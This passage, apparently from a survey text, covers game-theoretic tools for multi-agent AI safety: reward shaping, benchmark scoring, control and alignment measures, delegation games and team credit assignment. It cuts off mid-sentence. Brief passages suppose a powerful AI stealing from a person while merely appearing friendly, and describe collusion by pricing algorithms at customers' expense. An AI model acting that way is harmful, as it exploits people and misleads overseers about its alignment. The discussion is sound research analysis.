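Developers can have other reasons to race even when little depends on which of them wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from impatience and from the harm that one developer's risk does to others. Lower enmity weakens the contest but doesn't make developers more patient. Impatience plays no part in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the outcome depends only on who arrives first and how safely.

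### Rewarding progress without changing the equilibria

Partial credit changed the three-agent job because the agents kept the credit even if the job failed. Designers of learning agents often want to reward progress only to speed up learning, since an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to find out what led to the reward. Adding rewards carelessly can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that gets a bonus each time it approaches its destination may learn to go back and forth.

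Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by charging for lost progress. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi_i(s)$, a number that measures how promising state $s$ is for agent $i$. When the process moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent gets the extra reward

$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent at least as much. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are best for a single agent. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011.

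The proof is short. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi_i(s_1) - \Phi_i(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi_i(s_2) - \Phi_i(s_1)\big) + \cdots = -\Phi_i(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the process ends, the potential of the final state must be 0. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which no agent controls, so agent $i$'s payoff changes by the same constant under every joint policy. Best responses and Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. This holds even if each agent has its own potential.

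The guarantee applies to the set of equilibria, but not to which equilibrium the agents learn. Suppose the stag hunters have the same payoffs as before, but each first walks to the forest to hunt stag or to the field to hunt hare. Both start without experience and move at random. Each then gets a lower average payoff in the forest than in the field, so both soon settle on the field.

If each hunter now has a potential of 2 in the forest and 0 elsewhere, a hunter who walks to the forest gets 2 immediately and loses 2 when the hunt ends. Ignoring discounting, the totals don't change. But inexperienced hunters notice the early bonus before they learn about the later loss, so both try the forest. Together they catch the stag and learn that the forest yields 4 in total, compared with 3 in the field, so they have no reason to leave. A potential that favoured the field would have sent them to the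 hares just as reliably. The designer can therefore use shaping to steer a group towards a good equilibrium, but must know beforehand which equilibrium is good.

The same method would work for the three-agent job if the agents did it in stages. Each agent could get an advance for every subtask it finished and repay it at the end, whether the job succeeded or failed. The AND job would keep both of its pure equilibria at a value of 10, and all three agents working would still be a pure equilibrium at a value of 4.

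### Partial scores in benchmarks

Tests of AI agents can likewise count only complete successes or give credit for progress. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Frank Xu and colleagues released in December 2024, does both. It places an AI agent in a simulated software company and has 175 tasks, such as writing code or arranging a meeting. Some tasks require the agent to get information from colleagues played by other language models. The benchmark scores only the agent under test, so it measures how well one agent works among others rather than how well a team succeeds.

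Each task has several checkpoints worth points. The all-or-nothing score counts the tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score gives a completed task 1 and an unfinished task half the share of its points that the agent earned. In results from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%.

The gap of 9 points understates the agent's progress on unfinished tasks, because the benchmark halves the credit for them. Without the halving, the gap would have been 18 points and the partial score 48.3%. The agent didn't finish 69.7% of the tasks, so those 18 points mean that it earned about a quarter of the available points on them. The value of this partial work depends on the task. A half-written program may save hours for someone who takes it over, while a meeting with the wrong people may be worse than no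 meeting.

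## Measuring how far payoffs depend on others and agree with theirs

When each finished subtask earns a third of the credit, an agent in the three-agent job can decide whether to work without considering what its colleagues do, but its payoff still depends heavily on them. At a value of 10, an agent who works expects 3.33 if both colleagues shirk and 8 if both work. The colleagues also benefit from its work, but that is separate from how much they affect its payoff, since a friend and a rival can have the same power over someone's payoff and want to use it in opposite ways. This section first measures how much of an agent's payoff others control, then how far the agents' payoffs agree.

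### Own, partner and joint control

In 1978, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed a way to measure control as part of their interdependence theory. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) explains it with a couple whose apartment needs cleaning. The man rates the outcome +3 if both clean, −6 if he cleans alone, +8 if she cleans alone and −1 if nobody does.

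His ratings average −1.5 when he cleans and 3.5 when he doesn't, so his own choice changes his average by 5. They average 5.5 when she cleans and −3.5 when she doesn't, so her choice changes it by 9. They average 1 whether the two do the same thing or different things, so matching itself makes no difference to him. Kelley and Thibaut called these three quantities reflexive control, fate control and behavior control. The plainer names are own control, partner control and joint control.

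The same averages work for any table with two actions per agent. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 5 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. The averages are 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, a difference of 1.5. They are 4 if the partner cooperates and 0.5 if the partner defects, a difference of 3.5. They are 2 if the players match and 2.5 if they don't, a difference of 0.5. To turn the differences into shares of the payoff's variance, we square each one and divide by the sum of the squares:

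$$\frac{1.5^2}{14.75} \approx 15\%, \qquad \frac{3.5^2}{14.75} \approx 83\%, \qquad \frac{0.5^2}{14.75} \approx 2\%$$

The partner's actions determine most of a player's payoff in this game. The table gives the shares for some other games. For the three-agent job, the two colleagues together count as the partner.

| Game | Own control | Partner control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 15% | 83% | 2% |
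| Stag hunt | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Two cars | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| Matching game (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Three-agent job, AND, value 10 | 8% | 66% | 27% |
| Three-agent job, OR, value 10 | 2% | 61% | 37% |
| Three-agent job, thirds, value 10 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

An agent's payoff depends on others under both partner control and joint control, but only joint control gives the agent a reason to predict what the others will do. When credit is split in thirds, colleagues account for 86% of the variance in an agent's payoff, but their actions don't change what the agent gains by working. In the matching game, a player gains nothing by choosing one action over another without knowing or guessing the partner's action.

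The 1% figure for the cars looks too low. When car 2 moves from the autobahn to the beachfront, car 1 gains 3 if it is on the autobahn and loses 2 if it is on the beachfront. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so they count as joint control. The averages also give every joint action the same weight, including ones that sensible agents would never choose.

Control figures also depend on which actions the table compares. Borden points out that the apartment table compares cleaning with not cleaning, while a similar table about an evening at the cinema compares one partner's favourite film with the other's. Both partners see a film in every cell of the cinema table, so own control there doesn't measure how much either wants to go out. Control figures from tables built in such different ways aren't comparable.

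### Potential games

In some games, a single function describes everyone's incentives. A potential game is a game with a function $\phi$ of the joint action that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action:

$$\phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \phi(a_i, a_{-i}) = u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$$

This has to hold for every agent and every such change. (The potential in reward shaping is a different idea.)

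The three-agent job is a potential game. All three agents get the same benefit from success, and each pays only for its own effort, so we can take the value of success times its probability and subtract the cost of everyone's work. At a value of 10, this gives:

| Agents who work | Potential, AND | Potential, OR | Sum of payoffs, OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 4.88 | 14.64 |
| 1 | −0.64 | 8.36 | 27.08 |
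| 2 | −0.38 | 7.92 | 27.76 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 6.99 | 26.97 |

A joint action is a pure equilibrium if no single agent can raise the potential. This test gives the same pure equilibria as before under both rules. Every finite potential game has at least one pure equilibrium. When agents make improving moves one at a time, each move raises the potential, so they never return to an earlier joint action. Since there are finitely many joint actions, they must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium.

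The potential describes the players' incentives, not their welfare, so it can be highest at an outcome that is bad for all of them. Under OR, the potential is highest with one worker, but the sum of payoffs is highest with two, because the potential includes the shared benefit once and the sum includes it three times. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. Its potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect, so it is highest at an outcome that is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

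### Splitting a game into three parts

Many games have no potential function, but *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that every finite game is the sum of a non-strategic part, a potential part and a harmonic part.

The method draws the game as a network. Each joint action is a point, and a line connects two points if they differ in only one agent's action. Each line is labeled with how much that agent gains by moving along it. The network contains everything needed to find the equilibria, although it leaves out the payoffs themselves.

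The non-strategic part is whatever the network leaves out. It consists of amounts that an agent receives because of what others do, whatever it does itself. In the terms of Kelley and Thibaut, this is partner control plus a constant. Removing it from the prisoner's dilemma, and then adding 1 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, gives this game:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
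| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. But mutual defection is now better for both players than mutual cooperation, and it has the highest total payoff of the four outcomes. The original game was a dilemma because each player's choice had a large effect on the other's payoff, which neither player took into account when choosing. The incentives to defect were not enough on their own to make it one. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the non-strategic part of a game can make its equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

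The potential part contains the incentives that fit a single function, and the harmonic part contains those that cycle. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser could always win by turning over their own coin, so improving moves cycle forever. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium, but it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose each of their actions with equal probability.

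Most games have both a potential part and a harmonic part. In an example from the same paper, three drivers (here called Sara, Dan and Dee) each choose one of two roads. Sara loses 2 for each of the others who shares her road. If Dan and Dee share a road, Dan loses 1 and Dee gains 1. In the potential part, Sara and Dan each lose 1 if they share a road, and so do Sara and Dee. With this part alone, Sara would take one road and Dan and Dee would take the other. In the harmonic part, Sara loses 1 for each driver who shares her road, and that driver gains 1. Dan also loses 1 to Dee if they share a road. Adding the parts gives back the original incentives. The full game has no pure equilibrium, because Dan always wants to avoid Dee and Dee always wants to join him.

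When a game's harmonic part is small, the equilibria of a nearby potential game are approximate equilibria of the original game. If no payoff differs by more than $\epsilon$ between the two games, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no agent in the original game can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by changing its action. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition to build a score that is zero exactly when a game is harmonic, and uses the score to study when agents who keep adjusting to one another settle down.

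### Agents who hardly matter

*Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) tests mathematically whether an agent can safely ignore another agent that has almost no effect on its payoff. It calls agent $j$ ε-inconsequential to agent $i$ if switching $j$'s action never changes $i$'s payoff by more than $\epsilon$, whatever everyone else does. This is a worst-case measure, so effects can't cancel as they did for the cars. Car 2 is only 3-inconsequential to car 1, although its partner control over car 1 is close to zero.

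Suppose agent 1 can no longer see what agent 2 does. It knows which payoffs are possible for each of its own actions, and has to summarise them somehow, for example by the highest, the lowest or the average. Its possible payoffs might be:

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes up | 0.02 | 0 |
| Agent 1 goes down | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Down has the higher maximum, minimum and average payoff, so agent 1 goes down under any of these rules. If agent 2 goes left, this is a mistake, but it lowers agent 1's payoff by only 0.01.

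Brown and colleagues study potential games in which the potential is the welfare of the whole group, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is such a game in which losing sight of one ε-inconsequential agent leaves the best equilibrium with at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the welfare that the worst equilibrium had before. This holds for every reasonable rule for summarising the unknown payoffs, even if agent 1 picks the rule after seeing the game.

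Each mistake by agent 1 can lower welfare by at most $2\epsilon$, so a collapse takes a long series of them, with other agents adjusting in between. That requires a game with many joint actions. Brown and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for agents who usually choose their best response but occasionally try something else. If the summary always lies between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, and the game has fewer than $k$ joint actions, the group keeps at least a fraction

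$$1 - 8\epsilon(k-1)$$

of its best welfare in the long run, as the occasional experiments become rare. With three agents, two actions each and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, this is about 94%. With ten such agents there are 1,024 joint actions, and the formula no longer guarantees anything. The result is about what can happen in specially built games, and doesn't show that large systems usually fail this way.

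Giving every agent the same payoff function helps somewhat. If agent 1 then assumes that the hidden agent will do whatever is best for agent 1, that is also what is best for the hidden agent, and the best joint action remains an equilibrium. But if agents occasionally experiment, the group can still drift to a bad outcome. The group does better if all the other agents also can't observe the hidden agent and make the same optimistic assumption. It then keeps at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the best welfare, because no agent responds to details that the others can't see.

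### One number for agreement

Knowing exactly who controls what is not enough to determine whether the agents want the same things. They agree completely in a common-payoff game and disagree completely in a two-player zero-sum game. AI safety researchers have tried to find a number that measures where any other payoff table falls between these extremes.

Kelley and Thibaut had already defined such a measure, the index of correspondence. It compares how each person's choices affect that person with how those choices affect the partner. In a table with two actions each, it equals twice the covariance of the two payoffs divided by the sum of their variances, so it runs from −1 to 1. The couple with the dirty apartment scores 0.16. Kelley and Thibaut thought that people in close relationships re-evaluate their options in light of each other's feelings. In Borden's example, the man comes to dislike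 cleaning less because it pleases his partner and they can do it together, and the couple's index rises to 0.61.

The index depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying the man's original ratings by 10 leaves his preferences the same but lowers the index from 0.16 to 0.02. An ordinary correlation between the payoffs avoids this problem, and it equals the index when both payoffs have the same variance. The correlation is 1 for common payoffs, −1 for zero-sum payoffs and −0.69 for the prisoner's dilemma.

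But the correlation for the stag hunt is 0, although both hunters agree on the best outcome. In three of the table's four cells at least one of them hunts a hare, and in two of those one hunter gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Two other proposed measures rate the stag hunt as perfect agreement. One marks each agent's best response to every action of the other, then calculates the share of marked cells that both agents have marked. The other compares the ideal welfare, where every agent gets its favourite outcome at once, with the highest welfare that any joint action achieves. The last column below shows this gap as a fraction of the gap between the ideal welfare and the welfare if every agent got its worst outcome.

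| Game | Correlation | Shared best responses | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Two cars | 0.15 | 33% | 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 33% | 40% |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0% | 50% |

A cell that both agents have marked is a pure equilibrium, so that measure reflects stability more than agreement. It gives the cars and the prisoners the same score. The welfare gap has a clear meaning, but it requires a common unit for the agents' payoffs.

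All of these measures treat the two agents alike, so they can miss agreement that is one-sided. Suppose Alice picks a number $x$ and Bob picks a number $y$, both from 0 to 10. Alice's payoff is $x + y$ and Bob's is $y - x$. Each does best by picking 10, but Bob's choice is the best one for Alice, while Alice's is the worst one for Bob. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, which doesn't show this difference.

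A measure of behaviour can capture this. Given what agent $i$ does, it asks how well agent $j$ treats $i$ compared with the best and worst that $j$ could do:

$$\frac{u_i(a_i, a_j) - \min_{b} u_i(a_i, b)}{\max_{b} u_i(a_i, b) - \min_{b} u_i(a_i, b)}$$

where $b$ runs over the actions of agent $j$. Bob scores 1 towards Alice and she scores 0 towards him. A prisoner who defects scores 0 and one who cooperates scores 1. In the stag hunt, a hunter scores 1 by joining a partner who is after the stag, but has no score if the partner hunts a hare, because nothing the hunter does then affects the partner. The formula also doesn't mention agent $j$'s own payoff, so it needs an assumption about how $j$ chooses, such as that $j$ plays a best response.

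Some researchers object that the question is ill-posed. They argue that payoffs already include everything an agent cares about, so the payoff table fully describes how far the agents' interests agree. On this view, alignment is worth measuring separately only when the table lists money or other resources and we want to know how much the agents care about each other's share. Kelley and Thibaut used the idea this way when they compared a couple's payoffs before and after the partners considered each other.

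Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of how far payoffs agree. Suppose a person and a much more powerful AI system can each steal from the other. The AI gains 2 by stealing and the person loses 10. If the person steals, the AI retaliates and the person loses 100, so only the AI steals. Now suppose the person becomes just as powerful, so that either can steal on the same terms. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the two might cooperate if each expects the other to reason the same way. If they did, someone judging by behaviour would conclude that the AI had become friendly, although only the balance of power had changed.

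No single number can measure whether two agents rank outcomes similarly, whether one acts in the other's favour, and how much welfare is lost because they disagree. These are separate questions, and the stag hunt shows that the answer to one doesn't always settle the others.

### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues use four separate measures for delegation games. In these games, each person (a principal) hands all decisions to one machine (an agent). The agents choose the joint action, and the payoffs of both agents and principals depend on it. In the road example, the passengers are the principals.

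To compare payoffs without depending on their units, Sourbut and colleagues first normalise them:

$$u_\nu = \frac{u - c(u)}{m(u - c(u))}$$

Here $c(u)$ sets the zero point and $m$ measures the size of what remains. In the experiments, $c(u)$ is the average payoff over all outcomes and $m$ is the Euclidean length of the list of payoffs. Two payoff functions have the same normalised form exactly when they represent the same preferences.

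**Individual alignment** is the similarity between an agent's payoffs and those of its principal, which we mark with a hat:

$$IA_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(\hat{u}^i_\nu - u^i_\nu)$$

Individual alignment is 1 if two parties' preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. With the choices used in the experiments, it depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the two payoffs, and equals $1 - \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. For example, suppose the passenger of car 1 values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, with the usual penalties for congestion, and the car has the opposite taste in roads. The correlation is then −0.41 and the individual alignment is 0.16.

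**Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to the others by its own standards. If car 2 is on the autobahn, car 1's payoff can range from 2 to 3. If car 1 takes the autobahn with probability 0.9, its expected payoff is 2.9 and its capability is 0.9.

**Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' payoffs are to the group's welfare. It is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's normalised payoff and the group's normalised welfare, with agents with larger stakes counting for more. For two agents with equal stakes, the formula above applies, using the correlation between their payoffs. The two cars score 0.35, the stag hunters 0.29 and the prisoners 0.08.

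**Collective capability** is how far the agents rise above the worst equilibrium towards the highest welfare available. If the cars stay in equilibrium and average 3, their collective capability is 0. If they average 4 by tossing a coin for the autobahn and sticking to the result, it is 1. Any way of achieving this counts, including trust, contracts and shared signals.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that if we fix any three, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game.

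### Perfect control and large losses

Much AI safety work tries to make a machine do what its owner wants. In a delegation game, this means perfect individual alignment and capability, which aren't enough to ensure a good joint outcome. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 100, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 101 while the other gets 0. Two machines that serve their owners perfectly will both defect, so each owner gets 1 instead of 100. The loss is 98% of the distance between the worst and the ideal welfare, and Sourbut and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily close to 100% in two-player games with two actions each.

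Nearly perfect agreement between the machines doesn't prevent this either, as a game called the traveller's dilemma shows. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both get that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. If both name 100, either could get 101 (99 + 2) by naming 99 instead. The same reasoning applies to every number down to 3, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

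The players' interests are almost identical, because the lower number matters far more than the bonus. The correlation between their payoffs is 0.99 and their collective alignment is about 0.92, but they end up with 2 each instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that with enough actions, collective alignment can approach 1 while nearly all of the possible welfare is lost, so they measure collective capability separately.

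Even if the agents score perfectly on every individual measure and reach their own highest welfare, the principals may not reach theirs. Suppose each car has its passenger's preferences, but passenger 2's payoffs are ten times as large. The cars do equally well whichever passenger takes the beachfront, whereas the passengers' average is much higher if passenger 2 gets the autobahn. Neither choice could be improved for both passengers at once, but the cars don't weigh the passengers as the passengers' average does. This weighting is usually called calibration.

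### The bound and the experiments

The main theorem puts these problems together. Let $\hat{w}_\star$ be the highest average payoff the principals could have and $\hat{w}(\sigma)$ the average they get when the agents play $\sigma$. Then

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w}(\sigma) \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i(1 - IA_i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R(\sigma)$$

The sum on the left of the bound accounts for agents whose objectives differ from their principals'. It grows with $\hat{m}^i$, the size of principal $i$'s stakes. The constant $K$ is 1 for Euclidean length. In the square brackets, $w_0$ is the agents' welfare in their worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is their lowest welfare when they make mistakes as large as their individual capabilities allow. The difference between them is the welfare lost to mistakes. The other term in the brackets is the welfare lost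 by failing to cooperate, where $CC$ is collective capability and $w_\star$ is the agents' highest welfare. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder $R(\sigma)$ accounts for poor calibration and is zero if the stakes of all principals and agents are in the same proportion.

If the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars, and the cars respond perfectly but don't cooperate, only the cooperation term of the bound is left. The bound is then 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose. The bound is much looser when the cars' preferences differ slightly from their passengers'. If each car's individual alignment is 0.9 (a correlation of 0.98 with its passenger), the bound allows an additional loss of 1.73, which is large in a game where the highest average payoff is 4.

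A separate bound uses the lack of collective alignment to limit the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. For the cars, these are 6 and 4, so the gap is 2, and the bound allows up to 2.83. The cars could not close this gap by being more skilled.

Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes to see how principals do in typical cases. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9 and averaged the principals' welfare over 25 games at each step. Welfare rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to the small size of the games, which makes coordination easy. In games with up to a thousand outcomes, the pattern was similar but the bounds were looser.

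They also tried to estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An agent's payoffs for the sampled outcomes are enough to compare it with its principal, but judging its skill requires knowing what better or worse outcomes were possible, and an agent of fixed skill may never produce them. Telling individual from collective capability also requires observing the agents both alone and together. The games that people and machines face aren't random, so the relative importance of the four measures could easily be different in real interactions.

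### When cooperation fails and when it is unwanted

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to how far the systems' payoffs agree.

| Failure | Agents' objectives | Is cooperation wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Yes |
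| Collusion | Usually different, sometimes the same | No |

Miscoordination requires agents to have identical objectives, not just similar ones. Two runners who both want the gold medal have similar objectives but want different outcomes, while two members of a relay team can want exactly the same outcome. Agents with the same objective can still fail if they follow incompatible conventions. In one of the report's experiments, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. After one was trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules, one pulled to the right and the other to the left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Without this training, the same models failed in 2 of 40.

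Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome of a game with partly shared interests where some alternative would leave at least one player better off and nobody worse off, so conflict doesn't require hostility. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two cars sharing the autobahn are in conflict only if the alternatives include a coin toss whose result both would follow.

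Collusion is cooperation that benefits the group at the expense of others. After German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, investigators found that margins rose by 28% in local markets where two competitors both used them. The sellers' payoffs rose, so they were cooperating better by every measure in this section that counts only the sellers.

The same payoff table can describe a failure to cooperate or a failure to compete. When two countries that share a fishery face a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means limiting the catch, and mutual defection is the problem. Two shops can face the same payoffs when cooperating means keeping prices high, but then mutual cooperation is the problem, because customers pay the higher prices and the table omits their payoffs. Agents that are better at coordinating should miscoordinate less often, but Hammond and colleagues warn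 that more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

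## Dividing a team's result into individual payoffs

So far, each agent in the three-agent job has valued success at 10. In many teams, though, the job has a single result, and an employer or programmer decides how much of it goes into each member's payoff. Suppose success is worth 30 in total. If each agent gets a third, the payoffs are the same as before. Other ways of dividing the 30 lead the same agents to act differently.

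An agent that sees only the team's shared score can't tell whether its own action helped. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a team in which one agent does something useful while another is unhelpful. Both get the same reward, so neither can tell from it which action helped. Agents that learn from such rewards can become complacent, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

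Effort can be worth making even when its effect on the team's result is hard to detect. In the OR job, if one colleague works, an agent's effort raises the chance of success from 93.6% to 99.2%, which is worth 1.68 to the team. But the agent would need almost 90 runs with effort and 90 without before the difference in success rates reached twice its standard error.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, start with a "world utility" that rates the whole system and ask which private utility a designer should give each learning agent. The agents must be able to learn to raise their private utilities, and the world utility must rise when they do. Dividing the team's result among the agents often meets neither requirement.

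### Why sharing the output isn't enough

Suppose the job is worth $V$ and each of $n$ agents gets an equal share. As before, $\Delta_i$ is the rise in the probability of success when agent $i$ works, and $c_i$ is its cost of working. Effort is worthwhile for the group but not for the agent when

$$\frac{V}{n}\,\Delta_i(a_{-i}) \ <\ c_i\ <\ V\,\Delta_i(a_{-i})$$

For the second worker in the OR job, this inequality is 0.56 < 1 < 1.68, which is why that job had one worker too few.

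Unequal shares don't help. With one colleague at work, an agent needs at least 60% of the value before working pays, since 0.6 × 1.68 is just over 1. Two workers would need about 120% between them. (A negative share for the third agent would balance the books, but that agent would then lose money whenever the job succeeded.)

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that teams face this problem under fairly general conditions. In his model of moral hazard in teams, at least two agents choose efforts that nobody can observe, on a continuous scale. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, as does that agent's cost. An agent's payoff is its payment minus its cost. If the payments depend only on output and always add up to it, the efficient efforts, which maximise output minus total cost, aren't a Nash equilibrium.

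The proof is short if the payments also change smoothly with output. Let $x$ be the output and $s_i(x)$ agent $i$'s payment. At the efficient efforts, one more unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs. For those efforts to be an equilibrium, one more unit must also add as much to the agent's payment as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i)$$

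Both hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning that every agent receives the whole of each extra unit of output. This is impossible when the payments add up to the output, because each extra unit can be paid out only once. Holmström showed that the problem remains even if the payments jump at some levels of output.

For example, suppose each unit of effort by any of three agents adds 1 to the team's output, and an effort of $a$ lowers that agent's own payoff by $a^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 per agent. With equal shares, each agent receives only a third of the output it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/3. The team's output is then 1 instead of 3, and each agent's payoff is 0.28 instead of 0.5.

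The theorem allows a rule that sometimes withholds the output. If each agent gets 1 when output reaches 3 and nothing otherwise, an agent who slackens even slightly loses 1 and saves at most 0.5. But if output is 2.9, nobody on the team gets any of it. The team would be tempted to share it anyway, so an outsider must keep what the team forfeits for the threat to work. As with threshold public goods, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works.

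Holmström's result need not hold when its conditions aren't met. In the AND job, it is efficient for all three agents to work, and equal shares make this an equilibrium. Each agent either works or doesn't, so it can't shirk slightly, and it would lose more by stopping than it would save in effort.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays an agent for the difference its action made. Let $G(a)$ be the team's result under the joint action $a$, and choose a default action $d_i$ for each agent, such as shirking. Agent $i$'s difference reward is the team's result minus the result if agent $i$ had taken its default action and the others had done the same as before:

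$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(d_i, a_{-i})$$

This ranks agent $i$'s actions exactly as the team's result does. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the subtracted term stays the same and cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \big[G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})\big] - \big[G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})\big]$$
$$= G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The proof works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s own action. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines difference utilities in this general form and calls them "factored", meaning aligned with the world utility.

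If each agent's own cost is also subtracted from its payoff, then when an agent changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as welfare (the team's output minus total costs), because its choice doesn't affect anyone else's cost. Welfare is therefore a potential for the game, as defined in the previous section, so the joint action with the highest welfare is always an equilibrium.

In the OR job with a value of 30, a lone worker earns 13.44. A second worker earns 1.68, which is more than the cost of 1, and a third would earn 0.21, which is less. So exactly two agents work, as the team would want.

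Under AND, each agent earns 30 × (0.729 − 0.162) = 17.01 when all three work. This makes the efficient joint action very stable, but nobody working is still an equilibrium because a lone worker would earn only 0.84. Alignment guarantees that no agent gains by hurting the team, but it doesn't help when the team can improve only if two agents change their actions together.

The payments under AND add up to 51.03, although the expected output is only 21.87. Each agent is credited with the whole amount that would be lost without it, and under AND those amounts overlap. Under OR the payments fall far short of the output, with two workers earning 3.36 between them while producing 29.76. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to difference rewards because they don't have to add up to the output. They also require someone to know what the team would have achieved without each agent, which can't be worked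 out from the output alone.

An employer who paid 51.03 in wages for an output of 21.87 would lose money. If the default is instead working, an agent gets 0 when everybody works and −17.01 if it alone shirks, so its incentive is the same but the employer pays nothing. However, each agent must then accept a contract with a large fine for shirking. Neither problem matters when the agents are learning programs, because nobody has to fund rewards that are only numbers in a training process.

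Difference rewards also give learning agents a clearer signal. Suppose 100 agents each work on a subtask that succeeds with probability 0.9, or 0.2 if the agent shirks, and the team scores a point for each success. The team's score then averages 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so an agent will struggle to detect the 0.7 that its own effort adds. Subtracting the other 99 agents' score leaves 1 or 0 for the agent's own subtask, with a standard deviation of 0.3. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* argues that in large systems generally, subtracting the counterfactual result removes much of the noise from other agents' activity.

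The designer can also subtract the average result over the actions the agent might have taken, instead of using a fixed default. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* finds this easier to learn from but harder to evaluate. COMA, a training method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses the same idea. Du and colleagues explain that COMA trains a model to predict the team's result for each joint action. It then subtracts the average prediction over the agent's own options, weighted by how often the agent chooses each, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

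### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, who also introduced stochastic games, proposed another rule in 1953. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for what it adds on joining. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the team's expected output when the agents in $S$ take part and the rest take their default actions, the formula is

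$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \big[v(B_\pi + i) - v(B_\pi)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ in which the $n$ agents can join, $B_\pi$ is the set of agents who join before agent $i$ in that order, and $B_\pi + i$ is the same set with agent $i$ added.

In the AND job, the first agent to start working adds 0.84, the second adds 3.78 and the third adds 17.01. An agent is equally likely to be first, second or third, so if all three work, each gets

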